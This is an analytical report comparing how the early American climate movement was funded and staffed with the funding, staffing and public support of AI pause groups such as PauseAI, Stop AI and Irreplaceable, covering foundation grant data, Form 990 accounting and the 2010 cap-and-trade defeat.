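# Funding and staffing of the early climate movement compared with AI pause activism

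## What is being compared, and how to read the accounts

AI pause groups are organizations whose main public demand is to halt or slow the development of the most advanced AI. They began to appear in 2023, and at the end of 2026 they are still small, although most Americans share at least part of their worry. One explanation is that donors have spent very little on recruiting and training people. The American climate movement is about 35 years older and provides a way to test that explanation. US foundations began paying for climate policy expertise in the late 1980s. Groups that aimed to organize mass protests came roughly twenty years later and started with very small budgets. The comparison is meant to show which of these stages the AI groups resemble in money and staff, and whether money came before or after growth.

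### Wide concern, small crowds

In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults, 64% said that AI in the US is developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans said "too quickly". In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Question wording can change such results considerably, so *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys, all using random samples, and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each.

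On 17 September 2026, about two dozen people came to a rally against the AI race outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). A month later, the new nonprofit Irreplaceable held a walkout across 50 US cities and campuses, and KQED reporters again found about two dozen protesters at OpenAI's San Francisco office (*Freeze AI Now*, 2026). Counts from two sites are poor evidence of a national total, though one would expect the most motivated people to live in San Francisco.

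Some people who worry about AI don't want it stopped, so the gap between opinion and action is a little narrower than it looks from the headline numbers. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for what US companies should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise concluded from its own September poll that Americans want to slow development, not stop it. A group that demands a complete halt therefore speaks for a large minority.

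Gates (2026) argued for the funding explanation in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, writing that grassroots groups have had far less money than other parts of the AI safety field. Gates founded one such group, and the organizations in the roundup mostly described themselves, so this is testimony from people who want donations, though it may still be right. Rival explanations have little to do with money. Wiblin (2026) argued in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities already share the concern but don't yet consider it extremely important. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, gave a more specific explanation, repeated in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that the people who best understand the issue tend to dislike protesting.

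Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, by a researcher at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, lists five things a movement needs: a shared grievance, a trigger event (a public event that suddenly brings many new people to a cause), leaders with a compelling story, resources, and a political system open to change. Resources include money, networks and media attention. If the list is roughly right, a well-funded group could stay small because it lacks one of the other four.

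### The two causes in outline

Climate change became a national political issue in the US in June 1988, when James Hansen, a NASA scientist, told a Senate committee that he was 99% confident the recent warming was a real trend and not natural variation. In December 1997 governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set binding emission limits for rich countries. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against any treaty that exempted developing countries. President Clinton never submitted the protocol for ratification, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001. The next large attempt, a bill to cap national emissions and let companies trade permits, passed the House in 2009 and died in the Senate in July 2010. In November 2018, thirty years after Hansen's testimony, young activists from the Sunrise Movement occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader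 in the House, to demand a Green New Deal, a program of public investment in clean energy and jobs.

AI pause activism has a much shorter history. A pause usually means a moratorium on training systems more capable than current ones until developers can show that the new systems are safe. Most versions would rely on an international treaty, and existing products would stay in use. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The leading laboratories did not stop. PauseAI started in the Netherlands that spring, and PauseAI US developed alongside it as a separate organization with its own leaders. Stop AI, whose members have blocked entrances and risked arrest, followed in 2024. Irreplaceable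 launched in August 2026 and uses the word "freeze".

The climate comparison came partly from AI pause activists themselves. KQED reported that Irreplaceable's founders include several climate activists, and the Sunrise Movement is a partner in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. Felix De Simone, the organizing director of PauseAI US, began his career in environmental policy and told Transformer that climate campaigning had taught him not to let industry set the narrative.

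### Insider advocacy, mobilization and organizing

A budget total means little unless the reader knows what kind of work it paid for. Insider advocacy tries to influence policy through research, lobbying, litigation and negotiation with officials and companies. Mobilization means getting large numbers of people to act in public, for example by marching, calling officials or signing petitions. Organizing means recruiting and training people to lead others and keep acting over time.

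These definitions stay close to those the political scientist Hahrie Han gave in an interview with Good Authority. Han separates "lone wolves", who build power through information such as legal briefs and public comments, from mobilizers and organizers, who build it through people. Mobilizers and organizers both engage others, but organizers also invest in those people's development. Insider advocacy is somewhat broader than Han's lone-wolf model because it includes private negotiation as well as research.

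ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, is a fairly pure case of insider advocacy. It holds no demonstrations, and its best-known achievement is a statement on extinction risk that it persuaded British members of parliament to sign, as Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes. Most groups mix the three. PauseAI has published scenarios for what it would do with more money, and there is an item of each kind in them:

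- A policy director with expertise in international law would work on the group's proposals, which is insider advocacy.
- A public relations agency would run an international media campaign with a petition, which is mobilization.
- Grants to national and local chapters, and a search for people able to lead them, would pay for organizing.

The agency and the chapter money appear only in the scenario with €1.2 million or more. The categories overlap a little even here, because the policy director would also teach volunteers how to lobby.

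Mobilization and organizing take very different amounts of work. Han pointed out that collecting 1,000 signatures on foot once took weeks, while a well-written email to the right list can now collect them in hours. Organizing has not sped up in the same way, because it consists largely of one person coaching another. Commons Library's *How Organizations Develop Activists*, a summary of Han's 2014 book, describes it as work on members' motivation and skills as well as on their immediate tasks. A group that spends a million dollars on advertising may therefore gain a very long list of names but no one able to run a meeting.

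Han's evidence that the slower work is effective comes from two national organizations, one in health and one in environmental politics. Han compared pairs of local chapters that worked on the same issue in similar communities, where one got many more people involved than the other. The more successful chapters combined organizing with mobilizing. In separate field experiments, people were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings when an organization responded to their own goals and treated them as part of a continuing relationship. This is decent evidence about method but weaker evidence about money, because both organizations already had working chapters, whereas a group in its first year has to pay for its first organizer before it has any.

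### Reading a nonprofit's accounts

The main source for American groups is Form 990, the public tax return that US nonprofits file each year. It gives a group's income, spending, assets and number of employees. Organizations that normally take in $50,000 a year or less file only an electronic postcard with no accounts in it, so a movement's first year or two can be missing from the record. The returns also come late. A group whose financial year ends in December has until the following May to file and can extend that to November, so in December 2026 the returns for 2025 are only just appearing and there are none for 2026. Recent figures have to come from the groups' own statements or from their funders.

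Groups based outside the US, including the Dutch-based PauseAI, generally file no Form 990. By its own count, PauseAI ran on less than $600,000 in total over its first three years.

US nonprofits mostly take one of two legal forms. Donations to a 501(c)(3) are tax-deductible, but the law limits its lobbying. Under the test that many charities choose, one that spends $500,000 a year may spend at most $100,000 of it on lobbying, and no charity may spend more than $1 million. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without that limit and do some election work, but its donors get no deduction, and foundations are much less willing to fund it. Many campaigns run one of each under nearly the same name, so a single tax return understates a campaign's finances. Adding the two returns can overstate them, because the entities often pay each other for shared staff and offices, and those payments are counted twice. The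 same double counting occurs when a foundation gives to a regranting organization, which collects money from several foundations and passes it on as grants.

Some groups do not file their own returns because they work through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and manages money for a project without charity status. The sponsor usually keeps a fee, often 5% to 10%, and files one Form 990 covering all its projects. A climate or AI project can spend several hundred thousand dollars a year this way without a separate public total.

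Volunteers are even harder to see in the accounts. Form 990 has a box for an estimate of their number, but their unpaid time does not count as income or spending. How much this matters varies. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports about 20 regular helpers, each giving more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 others who fairly reliably turn up when asked. Twenty people at three hours each is 60 hours a month, a bit over a third of one full-time job. Even if the true figure is double that, one full-time paid organizer would work more hours, but would not have greater reach.

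The most common mistake is to use income as a measure of size. Under US accounting rules, a group that is firmly promised money over several years normally records nearly all of it as income in the year of the promise. If a grant has conditions, the group records the income later, as it meets them. Suppose a group wins an unconditional three-year grant of $900,000 in 2024, payable in equal parts, raises another $100,000 a year from small donors, and spends $400,000 every year. It would report income of about $1 million in 2024 and about $100,000 in each of the next two years, even though its spending stayed the same.

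| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income on Form 990 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cash received | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Spending | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

The group's income fell from $1 million in 2024 to $100,000 in 2025, but its operations didn't change, and it spent $400,000 each year. Judged by income, a rival that steadily raised and spent $500,000 a year would look half the group's size in 2024 and five times its size in 2025. Judged by spending, it would be a quarter larger in both years. The group's assets can also mislead, because the $600,000 it reports at the end of 2024 is all money the funder has promised but not yet paid.

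### Five measures

Spending is therefore the better guide to size, but it has to be compared in constant dollars. By the US consumer price index, a dollar in 1990 bought about as much as $2.40 did in 2024, and a dollar in 2007 about as much as $1.50. Unadjusted figures would understate every early climate budget relative to those of the AI groups.

The number of paid staff is a useful check on spending, particularly for organizing, where salaries are most of the cost. The employee count on Form 990 includes everyone who drew wages at any point in the year, so forty canvassers hired for one summer add more to the total than twenty permanent organizers. It also excludes contractors. A group's own staff list from a known date is often a better source.

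This report compares groups by years since founding, to avoid matching a new group with a mature one. PauseAI, three years old in 2026, is therefore compared with 350.org in 2011, three years after that group began. Measuring from the start of each cause instead gives a different result. In 1991, three years after Hansen's testimony, American climate advocacy was still mostly the work of scientists, lawyers and lobbyists. By this measure, the AI groups began street protests very early.

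Dependence on the largest funder is the share of a group's money that comes from its biggest single source. If the share is high, the group can collapse when that funder withdraws. The figure is hard to find because the public copy of a charity's return normally omits donors' names, so researchers have to work it out from the returns of foundations, which list their grants. It also needs to be averaged over the life of a grant. The invented group above got 90% of its income from one funder in 2024 and none from that funder in 2025, but the sensible figure for the three years is 75%.

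The order of events tests the funding explanation most directly, but it is also the hardest measure to interpret. It requires dates for a group's seed funding (the first grants or gifts that let it start and hire), its later large grants, and its growth in chapters, members or turnout. If growth came first, lack of money was not what held the group back at that stage. If money came first, it may have caused the growth, or the funder may have recognized a group that was about to grow anyway.

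A movement's size can also affect its funding. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a PauseAI organizer complained that effective altruists, who include many of the donors to AI safety, would not come to protests, and that they then cited the small protests as a reason to dismiss the pause. But Waging Nonviolence offers Greta Thunberg as an example of how fast a movement can grow. She began alone in 2018 with a placard outside the Swedish parliament, and the school strikes that followed drew in millions of students.

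## Foundation climate money from the late 1980s to 2007

The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a New York foundation separate from the larger Rockefeller Foundation, dates its first climate grants to 1984, four years before Hansen's testimony. In *Sustainable Development Program Review, 2005–2010*, two of the fund's program staff, Northrop and Bailey (2010), put its climate commitments from 1984 to 1992 at under $1 million in total and recalled only a handful of other foundations making modest grants for the same purpose. Much of the early work was bringing experts together so that scientists could settle what they agreed on and policymakers could hear it. The fund also organized and paid for some of the first meetings of climate advocates.

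After the 1992 climate convention in Rio de Janeiro, the fund made a binding treaty its goal. From 1995 to 1997, fewer than ten US foundations together gave less than $4 million for this work, including $700,000 from the fund. Some of that money paid for press work at the Kyoto talks, which Northrop and Bailey think helped bring about Vice President Al Gore's unplanned trip there, though they were judging their own employer's grants. After Kyoto, donors saw few openings in Washington, and several important donors stopped funding climate work. The fund turned to governors and mayors and gave $10 million to climate work over the next six years.

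The $4 million can't include most of what foundations were then spending on energy policy, because one new organization had far more than that to spend.

### The Energy Foundation

The Rockefeller Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts created the San Francisco-based Energy Foundation in 1991. The Hewlett and Packard foundations joined later. Accounts of the founding money differ. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Energy Foundation* reports a joint pledge of $20 million, the Rockefeller Foundation reports $100 million over ten years from all three founders, and the MacArthur Foundation reports investing $50 million, with matching grants from the other two. These probably describe one arrangement, with an opening pledge of $20 million inside a ten-year commitment of $100 million, of which MacArthur paid half. The full commitment averages $10 million a year, or roughly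 $23 million in 2024 dollars.

Published figures for the Energy Foundation's early staff are scarce. MacArthur names Hal Harvey and Eric Heitz as co-founders, and Zippia's *Energy Foundation company history timeline*, a less reliable source, adds Tom Strand. A regranting organization can operate with few employees because its grantees do most of the work. In 2000 the foundation made 147 grants worth $14.3 million, an average of about $97,000.

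Donors first pool their money by each giving a regranting organization a block grant, a large sum whose final recipients the organization's staff will choose. Nisbet (2018) explains in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* that pooling keeps donors from paying twice for the same work and lets applicants approach one funder instead of several.

The staff then chose which policies to pursue. The Energy Foundation concentrated on measures that would shift markets toward renewable power and energy efficiency. Many of these were decided by state utility commissions, the small regulatory bodies that set electricity prices. Power companies normally earned more by selling more electricity, so they had little reason to help customers use less. A commission could change this by letting a company set rates that covered the cost of an efficiency program plus some profit. To win such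 a ruling, which could affect millions of customers, an advocacy group needed a lawyer who knew the procedure and an economist who could defend the numbers under questioning.

Grants therefore went largely to groups that employed such people. Business-Managed Democracy, a website by the academic Sharon Beder, lists the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the Environmental Defense Fund among the preferred recipients, which it describes as dominated by lawyers and supporters of free-market economics. Beder is a critic, but the two groups began as environmental law firms.

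Nisbet treats the Energy Foundation as an early case of strategic philanthropy, in which funders choose the solution themselves and supervise grantees much more closely than a traditional charity would. Beder's *Foundation Funding* describes how environmental foundations in general monitor grantees through detailed reports, site visits and audits, and sometimes through their own representative on the grantee's board.

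The Energy Foundation's claimed achievements from its first twenty years include efficiency programs at major utilities and renewable energy mandates in dozens of states, which require utilities to get a set share of their power from renewable sources. It also claims to have launched wind power in the Midwest and solar power on the West Coast. Philanthropy Roundtable also calls the foundation influential, though its account is unsympathetic. Neither account shows how many of these laws would have passed anyway, and wind developers and farm-state politicians wanted some of them for their own reasons.

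The evidence that the policies worked once in place is better. Nisbet's later essay *Sciences, Publics, Politics* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019) cites research which found that the price of solar panels would not have fallen 99% since the early 1990s without market-building policies of this kind. Government research and Chinese mass production were also essential.

### Why funders preferred experts

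Funders' understanding of the problem probably mattered most. Nisbet describes them as seeing climate change mainly as a pollution problem that governments could solve by putting a price on carbon and steering markets toward cleaner technology. On that view, people who could design a workable rule were in short supply, and a large crowd would not have helped much with that. A funder who thought the main obstacle was the political power of fossil fuel companies would have had more reason to pay for organizers.

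The structure of American government also favored working at the state level. Giving Compass, a resource site for donors, notes that individual politicians can often block change and that the Energy Foundation deliberately sought policy gains outside the federal level. A state commission was much easier to influence than the Senate because it had only a few members and had to base its decisions on evidence.

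Energy regulation also produces results that a program officer can report to a board, such as a new mandate or an amount of electricity saved. Beder found that foundation officers who worried about accountability wanted specific, quantifiable results. Organizing is harder to report this way because a trained volunteer may lead a chapter for ten years or leave after a month, and the funder won't know which when the grant comes up for renewal.

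Tax law had some influence on what foundations funded, giving them a reason to avoid petition drives for legislation but hardly any reason to avoid organizing. Private foundations pay a penalty tax on money they spend on lobbying and may not earmark grants for it. The Energy Foundation began as a private foundation and became a public charity only in 2009–10, according to the conservative Capital Research Center. Its grantees could lobby within limits, but a charity may spend only a quarter of its lobbying allowance urging citizens to contact their legislators. Testifying before a utility commission doesn't count as lobbying, because the commission is an administrative body, but neither does training volunteers, holding meetings or staging a march that takes no position on a particular bill.

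### Polite reformers

The best-known criticism came from Mark Dowie, an investigative journalist and former editor of Mother Jones. *Book Examines Influence of Foundations on Public Welfare* (2001), in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, reviewed his history of US foundations. As Nisbet summarizes the complaint, several funders with different philosophies and different circles of grantees had handed their decisions to one staff, and the movement ended up with a single approach. The staff allegedly warned grantees who questioned the chosen policies that they could lose their funding.

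Dowie's main example was the restructuring of the electricity industry. In California, a 1996 law opened the power market to competition and let utilities charge customers for stranded costs, meaning past investments, many in nuclear plants, that competition would have made unprofitable. Consumer Watchdog, which still campaigns on the issue, puts the cost to customers at $28.5 billion. It complains that Ralph Cavanagh, NRDC's energy director, supported the charge and fought a ballot measure to undo it. In 1997, the San Francisco Bay Guardian accused the Energy Foundation of doing more for utility companies than for consumers or the environment, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *‘San Francisco Bay Guardian’: Foundations Under Scrutiny* (1997). The consumer advocate Ralph Nader said that "the network of funders has become a network of enforcers".

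The environmentalists did gain from the bargain, because the same law added a charge to electricity bills to pay for efficiency and renewable energy programs. Cavanagh had worked at NRDC since 1979, well before the Energy Foundation existed, so the foundation may simply have paid for a strategy that NRDC already believed in. Even so, once the main donors had pooled their money, groups that disagreed with the strategy had fewer places to seek funding.

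The sociologists Daniel Faber and Deborah McCarthy argued in their report *Green of Another Color* that foundations grossly underfunded the environmental justice movement, which works on pollution in poor and minority communities, compared with other parts of environmentalism. They also argued that the Energy Foundation had helped turn the climate debate away from political reform and toward market-driven engineering solutions. In a 2005 book edited by Faber and McCarthy, Robert Brulle and Craig Jenkins added that foundations had favored moderate groups. By the mid-2000s, these critics were warning that funders had built a movement of reformers too polite to beat the fossil fuel industry in a fight over federal law.

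Foundations had so much power even though they provided only about 7% of environmental nonprofits' budgets, according to Beder. She argues that members' dues cover running costs while foundation grants are tied to projects, so a fairly small grant can decide which campaign a large group takes up next. In 1990, a $275,000 grant made population one of the Sierra Club's major campaigns. Ken Ward, who spent 25 years as a campaigner and manager at Greenpeace USA and other groups, said the need to get grants renewed was one of the main limits on what the leading groups would do. He thought the same money would have produced much stronger work if it had been given as block grants.

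### What the grant records show

The critics relied heavily on interviews and well-known cases. In *Elitism, Pluralism, or Resource Dependency*, Delfin and Tang (2007) set out to check their claims against a large set of grants. The fullest figures are in an earlier working paper of the same title (Delfin and Tang 2005), which covers 1,118 environmental grants, worth $265.9 million, that 20 California foundations, including the Energy Foundation, made in 2000.

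The large national groups received 11% of the grants and 17% of the money. They would have received most of the grants if foundations had favored the establishment. Their average grant was $367,000, compared with $222,000 for everyone else, but the difference was not statistically significant. The foundations also made 140 grants for "direct action and services", a category that included grassroots organizing and protest, and 118 of these went to groups outside the national establishment. Delfin and Tang concluded that donors chose grantees by expertise, funding national groups for national issues and local groups for local ones.

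Their results on climate support this conclusion less well. A category called "atmosphere", which combined air pollution and climate change, had only 36 grants worth $3.2 million, about 1% of the total. National groups received an average of $143,000 per grant in this category, twice the average for other recipients, and the difference was significant. They also received larger grants for energy and transport, though the evidence there was weaker. Delfin and Tang attribute the larger grants to the technical expertise that the subject demands, which may be right. Their finding is roughly what the critics had described, though the critics explained it less charitably.

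The sample has other limits. One foundation, Packard, supplied 69% of the money, and its main environmental interests were land and ocean conservation. The "Others" category includes universities, botanical gardens, mainstream state-level groups and local chapters of national organizations such as the Nature Conservancy, so grants outside the national establishment often did not go to grassroots groups.

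Among the 117 organizations that answered a survey of the grantees, those whose main activity was direct action depended more on foundations than the others did, probably because their budgets were so small that even a modest grant made up a large share. Only ten such groups replied, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that foundations were willing to fund confrontation and that these groups would have struggled if a funder had withdrawn its support.

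Two of the critics later worked on *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* (Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues, 2017), which combined grant records from 1961 to 2000 with an inventory of the environmental organizations active in those years. Foundations favored groups that were older, held mainstream views or avoided protest. More than half of the grants went to the top 20 recipients. The share going to alternative approaches, especially environmental justice, had reached only a little over 5% by 2000.

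The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Delfin and Tang show that a good number of grants reached small and local organizations in one year. Jenkins and colleagues show that over four decades, groups that didn't protest had much better odds of receiving grants. Their inventory also lets them account for groups that received nothing, which a list of grants can't do, so their study is the stronger evidence on whether funders neglected protest. Neither study can establish whether grants led groups to avoid protest or went to groups that already avoided it. Most of the money in both studies went to environmental causes other than climate.

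### The baseline in 2007

Estimates of total climate giving vary a lot with the definition. Kueter's *Funding Flows for Climate Change Research and Related Activities* was published in 2005 by the Marshall Institute, a think tank skeptical of climate regulation. It counted only grants that foundations themselves had labeled as climate-related, which came to nearly $125 million for 2000 to 2002. The Energy Foundation was the largest donor, at $43.5 million, and the second-largest recipient, at $7.6 million, so some money may be counted twice. But Kueter left out general support for groups with several causes, and described the total as a minimum.

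*Design to Win*, a foundation-sponsored report that became the plan for the next stage of climate giving, put annual philanthropic funding for climate and energy at $210 million in 2007, or about $315 million in 2024 dollars. The Foundation Center, a research organization that tracks grants, put the 2007 figure for US foundations at $240 million, according to Osuri's *Charities Warm to Climate*. The two figures differ by about 14%, which is close for this kind of count.

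| Period | US dollars of the time | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–92 | Under $1 million in total | Rockefeller Brothers Fund climate grants | Northrop and Bailey |
| 1995–97 | Under $4 million in total | Grants by fewer than ten US foundations for work toward the Kyoto treaty | Northrop and Bailey |
| 2000–02 | $37–47 million a year | Grants that foundations labeled as climate-related | Kueter |
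| 2007 | $210 million | Philanthropic funding for climate and energy | Nisbet, from *Design to Win* |
| 2007 | $240 million | US foundation giving for climate | Osuri, from the Foundation Center |

Giving clearly grew, but the rows use different definitions, so one shouldn't calculate a growth rate from them.

None of these sources gives the share that went to organizing, but the California data allow a rough upper estimate. Direct action and services received 7% of all the money in that sample, or 15% of the money for specific programs. If climate funders had divided their money the same way in 2007, this category would have received between $15 million and $32 million of the $210 million. Organizing probably received much less, because the category also included services to communities and climate money leaned further toward national expert groups than environmental money did in general.

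Northrop and Bailey report that in 2005 the Rockefeller Brothers Fund decided environmentalists alone would never persuade a conservative Congress, and began looking for other advocates to support, including farmers, churches, labor unions and students. It learned that climate donors rarely funded anyone outside the environmental community. It found only a few possible grantees, mostly small and short of money, so a foundation that wanted to fund a mass climate movement then would have had to help start one.

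## The cap-and-trade years and how foundation money was divided

The largest climate funders aimed to cut emissions, not to start a mass movement. In 2006 the Hewlett Foundation and several others hired consultants to work out which grants would cut emissions most. The result was California Environmental Associates' *Design to Win* (2007). Its six sponsors included the Energy Foundation, and two of that foundation's co-founders, Hal Harvey and Eric Heitz, sat on the funders' steering committee. Harvey was by then at Hewlett.

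### A plan built around a carbon cap

The consultants first set a target of cutting the world's annual emissions in 2030 by 30 gigatons, about half the total they expected for that year. They consulted more than 150 experts and ranked the possible measures by cost, size and urgency. They gave urgency a lot of weight because a new coal plant would keep running for more than 50 years. The measures they chose would deliver 11 of the 30 gigatons. Cap and trade, a legal limit on emissions with a market in permits, underlay all of them.

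The consultants based their $210 million estimate of existing giving on interviews with 28 foundations. They asked for roughly $600 million a year more, for a total of about $800 million. Nisbet instead describes the goal as a rise to more than $600 million. The plan's itemized estimates could support that reading, since they put the annual investment needed at $525–660 million. That included $60–70 million for getting carbon policy adopted, less than the $90–100 million for efficient new buildings and appliances.

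In their plan, the consultants treated the public mainly as an audience. They recommended educating voters and consumers through the media to build support for new laws, but did not list organizing among the major gaps in funding.

In 2008 the Hewlett, Packard and McKnight foundations created ClimateWorks, a regranting organization they expected to invest more than $1 billion worldwide. Hewlett committed $500 million, the largest grant in its history, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics*. By 2018 ClimateWorks had received $1.3 billion and the Energy Foundation $940 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations are losing the fight against climate change*. Adding the two figures would count some money twice, because ClimateWorks gave the Energy Foundation $76 million between 2011 and 2015 alone. Much of the spending was outside the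 United States.

### Grants and advertising before the 2010 defeat

Nisbet's *Climate Shift* (2011), the fullest account of this period, examined 1,248 grants by nine foundations that had sponsored or followed the plan. The foundations gave $368 million from 2008 to 2010, of which 25 organizations received $182 million (49%). Nisbet's 2018 article dates the same $368 million to 2008–2011 and puts the 25 groups' share at more than half, but the original count is more reliable. Some foundations' records were missing, and estimating the missing amounts from each foundation's giving in earlier years raises the total to more than $560 million.

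The money followed the plan fairly closely. Foundations gave $39 million in grants associated with cap and trade and another $32 million for work on an international agreement or the policies of particular countries. Policy and economic analysis received more than $48 million. The largest recipient was the Bipartisan Policy Center, a centrist think tank in Washington, with $34.6 million. Nisbet found very few grants for grassroots organizing or for mobilizing activists.

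Funders paid to reach the public, mostly through advertising. In 2008 former vice president Al Gore announced that the Alliance for Climate Protection would spend $300 million over three years on a campaign to recruit 10 million advocates. Gore hoped to use the oil industry's methods of mass persuasion against the industry. The Alliance, a 501(c)(3), and its 501(c)(4) arm, the Climate Protection Action Fund, together raised and spent about $115 million in 2008 and 2009.

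In 2009 the two entities spent about $48 million, of which $34 million went on advertising and $14 million on everything else, including any organizing. 350.org spent $1.4 million on all its programs that year. The Alliance's advertisements sent people to a website where they could sign up for news and alerts. By the end of 2009 the Alliance had 2.5 million "members", a quarter of its target, at about $46 of total spending per name. Some of them no doubt did more than open an email, but the membership figure doesn't show how many.

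The American Coalition for Clean Coal, an industry group, also benefited from the announcement, using Gore's expected $100 million a year to persuade its members to give more. In 2009 it spent $31 million on advertising, nearly as much as the Alliance actually spent.

Clean Energy Works was the closest the campaign came to organizing. Environmental groups founded it in early 2009 as a coalition with labor unions, churches and others, and hired the lead field organizer from Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign. It had 45 staff and more than 200 field organizers across states and congressional districts, so the campaign did not neglect field work altogether. But it shut down in September 2010, soon after the bill failed. A field operation built for one bill can produce calls and meetings while senators are deciding, but it has little time to train people who will continue the work afterward.

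### Which side had more money

*Climate Shift* is best known for its claim that the advocates had more money than their opponents. Nisbet estimated that environmental groups spent $394 million on climate and energy in 2009, while conservative groups and industry associations spent $259 million. He suggested that the effort to pass the bill may have been the best-financed political cause in American history.

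The sociologist Robert Brulle, whom Nisbet had asked to review the financial analysis, withdrew his name from the study. Grist's *Opponents of climate bill far outspent environmentalists* (2011) presented a reanalysis, done with Brulle's help, which found that opponents outspent environmentalists 8 to 1 on lobbying and at least 4 to 1 on advertising in 2009.

The two sides were counting different things. Nisbet's totals cover all climate and energy work. The totals for the opponents rest on rough assumptions, for example that the US Chamber of Commerce devoted 25% of its program spending to the subject and most conservative think tanks devoted 10%. Nisbet also found that the two coalitions spent similar amounts on lobbying, $229 million and $272 million. But those figures include all lobbying, on any issue, by companies such as General Electric, which supported the bill. Environmental organizations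 spent only $12.8 million on lobbying.

Legal form also affected how much each side could lobby. About 19% of the environmental groups' climate spending came from 501(c)(4) organizations, which can lobby without a fixed limit, while about 85% of the opponents' spending came from organizations with that freedom, mostly trade associations. The advocates probably had enough money for a serious campaign, but they could spend a much smaller share of it than their opponents could on lobbying over a particular bill.

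### The argument for organizing

The Rockefeller Family Fund, which is separate from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, commissioned two reports on what had gone wrong. The reports served as background for a symposium at Harvard in February 2013, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *The Politics of America's Fight against Global Warming*. The Family Fund had paid for campaigns against the fossil fuel industry, so it was probably receptive to the idea that the movement had been too accommodating.

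The political scientist Theda Skocpol wrote the more influential report, *Naming the Problem*. Its main subject was the US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of a few large environmental groups and about two dozen corporations that led the push for the bill. Democrats from states with coal, oil or gas reserves reliably voted against limits on emissions, so the bill needed Republican votes. The coalition expected its business members to win those votes. According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013), Skocpol argued that the coalition had concentrated on congressional deal-making instead of energizing its political base.

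The opponents did have an active base. Conservative groups presented the bill as part of a wider threat of big government and higher taxes. Activists from the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that emerged in 2009, pressured swing-state senators, and several withdrew their support. Libertarian-leaning foundations had also given more than $550 million to free-market think tanks and conservative groups during the 2000s, though the money supported work on most forms of regulation, not just climate. Skocpol concluded that climate advocates needed lasting links between Washington insiders and organizations that could draw in many ordinary citizens.

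The journalists Petra Bartosiewicz and Marissa Miley reached a similar conclusion in the other report, *The Too Polite Revolution*. In Nisbet's summary, funders and their grantees believed that compromise with industry was the best route to a law, so they treated the public as "a kind of background chorus" and overlooked the need to invest in organizing.

A year earlier, in *Cultivating the Grassroots*, published by the watchdog group National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, Sarah Hansen had urged funders to give far more to grassroots groups in minority communities that sought climate policies based on social justice. Skocpol was mainly concerned with winning votes in Congress. Hansen's evidence included California's Proposition 23, a 2010 ballot measure to suspend the state's climate law, which oil companies backed. Voters rejected it by 61% to 39%, months after the federal bill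 failed.

Environmental groups recruited 3,200 volunteers for the California campaign, which made 2.8 million phone calls and targeted 481,000 voters in a turnout drive. The climate side, which opposed the measure, raised at least $25 million, over half of it from extremely wealthy donors, while the measure's supporters raised $10.6 million. California was also more favorable to climate policy than the US Senate. The result shows that climate groups could win with volunteers and a large budget, but not how much each contributed.

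### Other explanations for the defeat

A commentary from the Center for Progressive Reform, a network of scholars who support environmental regulation, described two competing explanations for the cap-and-trade bill's defeat in 2010. One was that environmentalists had brought it on themselves, and the other was that they had faced fossil fuel lobbying, the Tea Party, hostile media, the Senate filibuster and a president who gave the bill low priority. The commentary suggested that the press preferred the first explanation because gridlock in Washington was boring.

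The Senate alone may be enough to explain why the bill failed. The bill needed 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Almost all Republicans in Congress opposed it, and moderate Democrats from Midwestern states that depended on coal, manufacturing or farming were reluctant to support it. The fight over health care also took up much of the available time and political effort.

Public concern about climate change peaked in 2006 and 2007, when unemployment was at its lowest in a decade, and fell as people lost their jobs in the recession. Economists found the same relationship between unemployment and concern across states and counties. A large organizing program might have limited the decline, but the recession would have made that difficult.

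The Tea Party gives Skocpol's side a good answer to part of this. It was an obstacle, but senators took it seriously, which is evidence that active citizens could influence their votes. The Tea Party's influence is much weaker evidence that foundations could have built a similar movement for climate. Foundations had less than three years between the plan in August 2007 and the bill's failure in July 2010 to hire organizers, find local leaders and set up groups in the states that mattered.

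Research on other policy fights doesn't suggest that more money would have been decisive either. A study of nearly 100 policy issues, led by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner, found that coalitions with fewer resources were no more likely to lose. That weakens the case for the funders' confidence in a $600 million plan, but it should also make the critics cautious about what a larger organizing budget would have achieved. The 2010 defeat is consistent with the argument for organizing but isn't strong evidence for it.

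Foundations also didn't control most of the money, which is another problem for the critics. The large environmental groups had more than 12 million members in the early 2000s, and most groups got between 60% and 90% of their revenue from direct contributions. The hedge fund manager Julian Robertson, for example, gave the Environmental Defense Fund more than $40 million between 2005 and 2009, almost a third of what it spent on climate in those years.

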